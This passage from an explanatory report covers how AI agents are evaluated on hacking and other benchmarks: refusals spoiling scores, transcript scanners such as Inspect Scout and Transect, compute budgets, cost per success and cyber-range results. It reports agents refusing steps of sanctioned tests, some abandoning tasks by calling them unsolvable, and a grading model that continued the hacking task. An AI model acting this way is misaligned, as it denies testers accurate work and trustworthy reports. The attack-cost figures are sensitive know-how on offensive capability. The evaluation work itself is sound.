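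Some models also worked badly with the scaffold. AISI had told them to call a tool in every message, but B1, B2 and B3 did so less than 75% of the time. Each time a model didn't, the scaffold sent a reminder to carry on, which used up tokens and cluttered the record. A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. Other failures could have come from either the model or the agent. A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating the same tool calls.

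The GPT-4.1 scans almost never flagged the newest models, A4 and B5. For B5 this is weak evidence, because the scans covered only the commentary a model wrote alongside its tool calls, and more than three quarters of B5's messages had none. AISI had noticed B5's refusals and policy warnings while reading transcripts by hand, and the phrase search showed how common they were.

AISI did not report fixing these faults and rerunning the tests. It thought B4 might have had a much higher pass rate, but it couldn't tell how many more tasks any of the models would have solved. It recommended that evaluators actively look for evidence against their own results, check them by several methods, and publish the outcome of those checks with the scores.

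### What to do with spoiled attempts

Suppose an agent makes 160 attempts, half at easy tasks and half at hard ones. It succeeds in 60 and fails in 100. The transcripts show that 30 of the failures ended in refusals and 20 in tool errors, which leaves 50 ordinary failures.

| | Successes | Ordinary failures | Refusals | Tool errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
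| Hard tasks | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The success rate depends heavily on how the testers treat the 50 spoiled attempts:

| Treatment | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them all as failures | 60/160 | 38% |
| Drop the tool errors only | 60/140 | 43% |
| Drop them all | 60/110 | 55% |
| Drop them all, but give easy and hard tasks equal weight | (50/70 + 10/40)/2 | 48% |
| Count them all as successes | 110/160 | 69% |

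Dropping the spoiled attempts amounts to assuming that the agent would have succeeded in 55% of them. But most of them were at hard tasks, where the agent succeeded in only a quarter of the attempts that ran properly. Without them, the sample is mostly attempts at easy tasks. Equal weighting corrects for this and lowers the estimate to 48%.

Even the 48% estimate could be too low, because a model might refuse only when it has got far enough to see that its next command is an attack. The refused attempts would then be the ones more likely to have succeeded. Dropping attempts in which the agent gave up probably makes an estimate too high, because agents tend to give up when they are stuck.

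The transcripts alone therefore leave a range of 38% to 69%, which testers can narrow by fixing the faults and repeating every attempt at the affected tasks, including the successful ones. If they repeat only the failures, some attempts that would have failed even without the faults get a second chance, and the score goes up through luck.

The effect of refusals on pass@10 also depends on how they are spread across tasks. If an agent that cooperates has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt, its pass@10 is 89%. Refusing a random 30% of attempts lowers this only to 78%, but refusing every attempt at 30% of the tasks lowers it to 62%. AISI didn't publish a full breakdown for B4. B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that AISI plotted, so its refusals may have been concentrated on certain tasks.

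### Inspect Scout

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand after every test is impractical. In February 2026, UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduced an open-source tool for this, which AISI built with Meridian Labs. Testers write "scanners" that each look for a particular thing in every transcript. Some scanners match fixed text, such as an error message, and others ask a language model a question. CAISI similarly used language models to search for cheating, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

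*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use Scout. The team included researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR. The paper's main example is a set of Cybench attempts with unexpectedly low scores.

The first step is to decide the purpose of the analysis, which here was to check whether the scores were valid. The next steps are to collect the logs in a database and then read some of them, including successes, failures and suspiciously quick solutions. The team found agents that called important steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

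In the fourth step, the team turned its general worry into a question it could answer from the transcripts, namely whether refusals were causing the failures. It then built a scanner, checked it against human labels and used the results. For example, testers might rerun the attempts in which the model refused.

In the second step, the team filtered out incomplete runs. If crashes are more common on hard tasks, this creates the same bias as dropping spoiled attempts. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, Scout records which limit ended a run, so testers can at least identify the attempts that ran out of tokens.

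The scanner sorted transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). It read each transcript as a whole, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. In 2025 AISI had found it more reliable to scan one message at a time, but that method makes it hard to distinguish a passing objection from a lasting one.

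### Checking the automated reader

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. Two numbers matter most. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a refusal, and recall is the share of real refusals that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 400 transcripts, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 and chose correctly among the four labels 99% of the time. These scores are high, but a single researcher supplied the human labels, and Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. Some agents also abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable. Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to cover this and checked the scanner against the same validation set, which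 was no longer an independent test.

The wider definition also makes the results harder to use for elicitation. An agent that calls the task unsolvable because it can't find a way forward now counts as refusing, so a tester who takes every refusal as a sign of hidden ability will overestimate what the model can do.

The refusal scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it. Scanners can also refuse to read a transcript, report things that aren't there, overlook items in the middle of a long text, and favour answers from models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner explain its decision and cite the relevant lines before it gives a label, and validating it again whenever its model changes.

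Even a scanner that is good by most standards can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, and the scanner finds 95 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That makes 198 false alarms, about two thirds of everything it flags. A person who reads the flagged transcripts can remove the false alarms but won't find the five missed cases, so testers also need to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts. For matters of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful, several people should label the transcripts, ideally without knowing the scanner's results or what the researchers hope to find.

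### Transect

Some agents now work for days and hand parts of the job to other agents, so even one transcript can be too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on Scout that AISI released in October. The tool puts the whole run on a timeline. Some entries are recorded facts, such as token use, messages from human operators and when compaction occurred. Others are labels from a language model, which divides the work into phases using a list of activities that the tester defines. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes.

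They tried it on an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 that had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run used about 13 million tokens and launched 79 sub-agents. Only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens for new work. Early on, the agent spent a long time sorting out permissions, often with help from the operator.

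This could mean that the model is poor at coming up with ideas, that the scaffold gave it too little support for scientific work, or that its scientific thinking never appeared in the log. Pilditch and colleagues say the timeline can't show which explanation is right. It does suggest experiments, such as fixing the permissions in advance or making the agent compare several ideas before it starts writing.

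Opus 4.7 also labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake five times. Nobody compared the labels with independent human ones, and using one model as both agent and judge risks the favouritism that Dubois and colleagues warn about.

### Explanations after the fact

A reader with hundreds of pages of transcripts can find a passage to support almost any explanation of why an agent failed. Automating the reading doesn't remove this problem, because the tester still chooses the model, the categories, the length of text to label and the statistics, and can keep adjusting them until a pattern appears. Pilditch and colleagues call this a "garden of forking paths", a term from statistics.

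Pilditch and colleagues found that the agent began a new phase of work within ten steps of 28 of the operator's 57 messages. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that the messages often changed the agent's course, but the researchers rightly present it only as a coincidence in time. The run had 129 phases in 580 outputs, so if the phases had been evenly spread, almost any moment would have had a new phase within the next ten steps.

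Testers can guard against this by comparing failures with successes. If an agent loses track after compaction in eight of ten failed attempts, that is weak evidence of why they failed if it also happens in eight of ten successful ones. AISI scanned both solved and unsolved tasks in its 2025 study. Dubois and colleagues advise reporting figures for all the transcripts and using single examples only as illustrations.

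Pilditch and colleagues add that testers should fix their categories before comparing runs, include "none of the above", and set some transcripts aside for testing the categories. If those transcripts lead to a change in the categories, the next test needs new transcripts. Transect can replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If the labels then change more than they do between ordinary repeats, a name like "Hypothesising" may have influenced the model more than its definition did.

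The software doesn't enforce most of this. If the tester doesn't say which attempts to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one, which is an unhelpful default for investigating failures.

The best way to check an explanation is to change the suspected cause and run the task again, with enough attempts to rule out luck. Repeating a short hacking task takes little compute, but when a run uses 13 million tokens, testers may be able to repeat it only a few times and will leave many plausible explanations untested.

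## How the compute budget changes the score

An agent can also fail because it reaches a cap on tokens, turns, time or money. These caps keep tests affordable, and until late 2025 evaluators had little reason to raise them. Models tended to lose track of what they had done, recover badly from mistakes and plan poorly over long runs, so they usually still failed when given a larger budget.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this no longer held for hacking. Each had run part of its private test set on models from November 2025 and earlier, with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent loop. AISI turned on compaction, and Irregular did something similar. Older models benefited from the higher limits, and newer ones benefited more, making productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about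 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Those tasks would have looked impossible at 10 million tokens, even though that is four times the limit in AISI's 2025 transcript study.

An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost just under $60. Irregular paid less than $1 a run for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. Repetition makes testing expensive, since running 71 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,000 per model at AISI's average.

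AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the agent. It also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it tested only hacking.

### Log-linear scaling and cost per success

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

s(B) = s(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

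Here s(B) is the success rate at budget B, B₀ is a smaller budget and g is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 points. Reaching 40% would take a budget of about 180 million tokens, and reaching 50% about 660 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) also found no plateau in simulated attacks on networks, though the pattern must break down eventually because no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks.

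Whether an attacker would pay for the extra tokens depends on what a success costs. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had already suggested a very similar measure for language models in general.

In one of Irregular's examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. It solved a challenge that involved moving through a network in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Although these success rates are low, Irregular thinks many attackers could afford even $1,000 per success, at least those who try many targets and lose little when they fail. Like pass@10, cost per success is less useful for assessing an attack on one closely watched system.

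The limit on each run also affects the cost per success. Successful runs on the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because they ended when the agent succeeded, while failed runs carried on. If every successful run had cost less than $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

The table converts AISI's example of 5% and 30% into prices, assuming that a million tokens costs $1 and ignoring the savings from runs that succeed early.

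| Budget per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $40 |
| 3 million | 8% | $37 |
| 4 million | 10% | $39 |
| 10 million | 18% | $57 |
| 50 million | 30% | $167 |

AISI expects the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget grows, and it suggests looking for the lowest point to avoid overspending. On a log-linear curve, that point comes where the success rate is about 1.4 times the gain from each doubling of the budget, which here is at about 3 million tokens. A tester who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30% with a larger budget.

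The dip is therefore a good guide to what an attacker might pay, but stopping there is a poor way to find the limit of the model's ability. Few runs succeed early on the difficult challenges that AISI and Irregular plotted, so the dip should come at a larger budget. Even then, the budget that makes a success cheapest may be too small for the hardest tasks.

When an agent never succeeds, testers have no cost per success to report. Irregular recommends that they state how much they spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

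### One agent on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect outside hacking. Their main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same ReAct agent on five benchmarks and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions.

In one condition, the agent received oracle feedback, and a run ended as soon as it submitted a fully correct answer. In the other, the only feedback after each submission was a message that the answer had been saved. In both, the agent could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something quite different. To prevent endless loops, the software ended a run when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

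The researchers added AISI's existing results for 71 hacking tasks and the simulated network attack "The Last Ones". This brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran on all seven.

They presented the results as cumulative success curves. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The success rate at budget t is then:

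runs that had succeeded by t tokens / all runs

One long run gives a result for every smaller budget, which saves a great deal of money. For example, a run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. AISI calls the resulting plot of score against compute a capability curve.

Estimating an agent's score at a small budget from a run with a larger one can also make that score too low. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) pointed out that people choose different strategies when they expect to work for a day than when they expect to work for a week. Similarly, an agent that knew it had only a million tokens might hurry and solve a task within that budget that would otherwise have taken it 2 million. METR didn't know how large this effect is in practice.

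The table compares typical published budgets with the larger ones McFadyen and colleagues tested. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in the benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
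| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software tasks | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The two large gains varied widely between models, with margins of about 11 and 10 points either way. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each one is worth more than eight points.

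The flat result on HealthBench can't show what agents might have achieved with a scaffold that kept them working usefully. Every run without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and none used up its 10-million-token budget.

### The two figures for software

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

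The difference comes mainly from where each comparison starts. For SWE-Bench Pro, the paper measures the gain from 16 million to 30 million tokens, which doesn't overlap with AISI's range. For TerminalBench, it measures the gain from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, which is less than half a doubling, while AISI's range of 1 million to 10 million covers 3.3 doublings. If every doubling raised the score equally, the paper's range would account for about 14% of AISI's gain.

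AISI doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. Either way, a log-linear curve predicts a gain of about 2 to 3.5 points on TerminalBench over the paper's range. The measured gain of 1.3 points is a little lower, so the curve was probably already flattening in that range.

It's less clear which starting point is fairer. TerminalBench normally sets time limits, which McFadyen and colleagues converted into tokens using their own runs. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so a budget near 1 million tokens is closer to normal practice for most tasks. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. Going beyond 250 turns would add almost nothing to the score, but a limit of 50 gives the agent only about half a million tokens and may lower the score a lot.

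Readers often can't tell which kind of test was run. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 28 didn't give the number of submissions allowed.

There is therefore good evidence that fixed budgets understate what models can do in hacking, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. For software, whether a fixed budget understates ability depends on how tight it was, and for HealthBench there is little evidence that it does.

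### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, succeeds more often on the same tasks, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of tokens it writes to solve them.

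They fitted a line to each measure against model release date, for the five main benchmarks and the hacking tasks. Reach improved on all six. Between the oldest and newest models, it rose by about 49 percentage points on the hacking tasks and 63 on FrontierMath, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on all of them except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On the hacking tasks, the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the oldest. Comparisons like this can mislead because newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. On the 27 hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest still wrote only about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

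Newer models also gained more from each increase in budget on the hacking tasks, and to a lesser extent on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. A tight budget therefore understates newer models' ability more than older models', which makes progress look slower than it is. It also lowers estimates of models' time horizons. However, according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

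### Why the curves rise smoothly

An agent's average score can rise smoothly with compute even when its success on individual tasks changes abruptly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that the successful runs on any one task tend to need similar amounts of compute. Below that amount the agent almost never succeeds, and well above it more tokens add little.

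Suppose a test has ten tasks, which need 1, 2, 4, 8 million tokens and so on, up to 512 million. Each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve one more task and raises the score by ten points. Plotted against the budget on a logarithmic scale, the average score follows a straight line, although the result for each task jumps from failure to success. If no task needed between 8 million and 512 million tokens, the curve would be flat over that range, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

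Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, though with a lot of variation. AISI found this by comparing the human time for 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

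AISI describes the relationship between the time a task takes a human and the tokens it takes an agent as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. These figures are inconsistent if the exponent gives tokens as a function of human time. Even with an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or 300,000 if the one-minute task took 5,000. AISI may instead have fitted human time as a function of tokens.

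Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) warns against confusing two reasons for rising compute use. A model may use more compute to do better at the same task, or because it is now doing larger tasks. On the ten imaginary tasks, the increase would come entirely from larger tasks. The agent would be no more wasteful than before, and a person would also charge more for a week's work than for an hour's.

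### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them serially, in one long run, or in parallel, in ten separate runs of 1 million. If a task needs 8 million tokens of continuous work, the long run may solve it and all ten short runs will fail. If an agent can answer a question in 20,000 tokens but often starts from a wrong idea, ten short runs are better.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting their existing runs short. The scores below are for the largest budget tested on each benchmark, and the ten runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

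| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the question-and-answer benchmarks, where the agent has no files or programs to build up over time. On the other three benchmarks, it helped only at budgets near the top of the tested range. Newer models benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long run.

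Some of the gain on HealthBench could come from grading errors. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and compared with two stronger models, it marked 17% of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, but that would be true only of an average. The comparison counts the best of ten runs, so one generous mark can turn a failure into a success, and a harsh mark on another run can't reverse it. The errors tended to cluster on the same conversations, which would limit this effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

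Other researchers have found that long runs lose their advantage as budgets grow. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that separate short attempts could beat an agent on the same budget, partly because an agent's record grows as it works, so each further step uses more compute.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Repeated independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts will beat the best of the smaller group ten times out of eleven. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at first, but all gained less at the largest budgets. A good test of a model's limits would therefore use runs long enough for the task and repeat them.

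### Counting any right answer

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, even when the agent had received no feedback. An agent that submitted 12 different answers would get full credit even if only the fifth was correct.

Counting a task as solved if any one of the agent's answers is right matches real use when the user has an easy and reliable way to check each answer. Someone breaking into a computer can see whether an exploit works, and a programmer can run a good set of tests. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't pick the right answer out of 12. For that user, the score measures whether the agent ever came up with the right answer, which is a more generous standard than whether it gave useful advice.

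Oracle feedback is realistic in a capture-the-flag task, where a flag either works or doesn't, but much less so on an exam. The table shows how many percentage points the agents gained between their first submission and their best result.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
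| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

The difference between the conditions was statistically clear only for the first two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of their gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by elimination, but knowing that an answer is wrong still gives a large advantage in an exam.

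Many published tests allow only one submission. The earlier comparison of budgets leaves out most of the benefit of allowing several, because agents could resubmit at both the typical and the larger budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, while allowing repeated submissions added more than 12 points, even without feedback.

As a check, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs in which agents got no feedback, using only the first or last submission, which they thought was arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where an agent may have a correct proof in memory but submit a flawed revision.

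McFadyen and colleagues report that SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because the agents kept a correct answer once they had found one. This can only be true of scores based on the last submission, since their figures show a 12.7-point gain after the first. They don't give the rescored results, so readers can't tell how much scores fell on the other benchmarks.

The findings about serial and parallel spending held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. An agent with such a selector would be a fairer test of what a user without an answer key could achieve. For hacking, where the attacker can tell from the target whether an attack worked, counting any success is usually reasonable.

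### Cheaper tests

It is hard to afford a large compute budget for every new model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running the GAIA benchmark once on a frontier model can cost $2,829, before any savings from reusing stored text.

Evaluators can save money by predicting the results of long runs from short ones. The full test that Jorgensen and colleagues used has 107 tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, which allows up to 26.75 billion tokens per AI model. They found that a Bayesian model fitted to just 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models. Those 20 runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the full allowance.

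This could help evaluators decide which models need the full test. But telling two generations apart is easier than predicting what the newer one will score at 50 million tokens, and Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Safety testers often care most about those tasks. If a new model can break into a kind of system that no earlier model could, the earlier models' results and the new model's own short runs may give no sign of it. Jorgensen and colleagues concluded that evaluators will have to keep making runs longer, with prediction as a supplement.

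AISI's optstop tool saves money by cutting the number of repeated runs rather than the length of each run. In Pilditch's trials, the tool stopped testing once the score was known with 97% confidence to within a range of five percentage points, or once that range had stopped shrinking. Each trial was planned as ten repetitions of about 200 questions or writing tasks, close to 2,000 short runs in all. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores after all planned runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

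Agent tests have far fewer runs to cut. AISI's 71 hacking tasks, run five times each, give 355 results. At a success rate of 50%, the 97% range would still be at least 11 points wide after all 355, so the tool's precision rule would never stop the test early at the setting Pilditch used. The second rule might stop it, or a tester could set the precision rule to accept a wider range. AISI acknowledges that smaller tests may save fewer runs, but avoiding even a few is worthwhile when each run is long and expensive.

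The main trials didn't use optstop's safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. Evaluators can run the whole test while optstop records when it would have stopped, which seems the sensible way to start using it with agents.

A precise score can still be far too low if the compute budget is too small, so the money optstop saves would be better spent on longer runs.

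### When a budget is large enough

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. Testers could then choose a budget that is high enough without using the largest one every time.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) formally defines something similar, the minimum sufficient budget. This is the smallest token budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays above that level at all larger budgets. On two sets of routine maths problems, 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, was enough. On harder problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, no budget met the definition.

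A 95% rule may be too loose for dangerous abilities. If a model eventually solves 60% of AISI's 71 hacking tasks, the rule would allow testers to miss two of the solved tasks, and those two could be the most serious. AISI plans to check reach, which is stricter because it means looking for newly solved tasks at each larger budget.

Testers would also need enough runs to detect that a larger budget lets a model solve a new task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if the model solves it at least twice. If a larger budget raises the chance of success from zero to 10% per run, the model has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. Reach would usually appear unchanged, even though the model had gained an ability that a patient attacker could use. With 20 runs, the chance of detecting the new ability is about 61%.

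Small samples can also make a flat curve look as if it is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if the second half of the budget adds at least 0.3 percentage points, a rate of one point per tenfold increase in budget. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each condition, a single late success adds 1.7 points.

A budget that is large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off earlier than those of the newer models, so testers who kept the old models' budget would have missed some of the improvement. The budget needed also depends on the agent and the submission rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4's score levelled off without feedback but was still rising at 5 million tokens with feedback, so a minimum budget found under one rule may not apply under another.

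Testers can confirm that a budget is large enough only by trying a much larger one, at least on a sample of the hardest tasks, and finding that scores don't improve. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models in the study were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI says the latest models have scored higher still with 100 million or more.

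## Cyber ranges and time horizons

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, while an attack on a company's network takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests agents on these longer attacks using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which experts have arranged weaknesses in a chain. The agent starts with access to the network, and its score is the average number of steps it completes across several runs.

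In March 2026, AISI published results from two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This increase is probably relative to the score at 10 million tokens, since it would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and AISI later reported the model's average at 100 million tokens as 16. Each doubling of the budget therefore added a little under two steps for Opus 4.6. At that rate, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to finish the whole range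 reliably.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each remaining one, so the number of steps overstates how much of the work an agent has done. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

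AISI observed no plateau as token budgets grew, but it has less evidence for large budgets. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had at most 10 million tokens. Three other models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models did level off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. These were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, a version of Mythos Preview that had already completed most of the steps. The other three were still improving. A model counted as levelled off only if none of its five runs completed any more of the 32 steps between 50 and 100 million tokens.

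### The first full completions

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It finished three and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the few runs that got through the later steps.

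AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives results for that checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to finish the range.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps | Finished The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | Never |
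| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

AISI concluded that later versions of one model can noticeably change the institute's estimate of what the best models can do. The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for this. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of 20 runs between them, one would still finish at least three more runs than the other about 37% of the time by chance. Cooling Tower also supports the conclusion, because the newer checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts and no model had finished it before.

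When a test is a chain of steps, an agent that can't get past one step can't try the later ones. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower's network, so AISI warned that its failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers could start some runs further along the chain, much as AISI helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet past obstacles in 2024.

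It can also be hard to tell why an agent stalls. In July, UK AISI pointed out that the number of steps a model completes can't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. Because AISI had so few ranges, it considered them weaker evidence than its short tasks.

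UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by August. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

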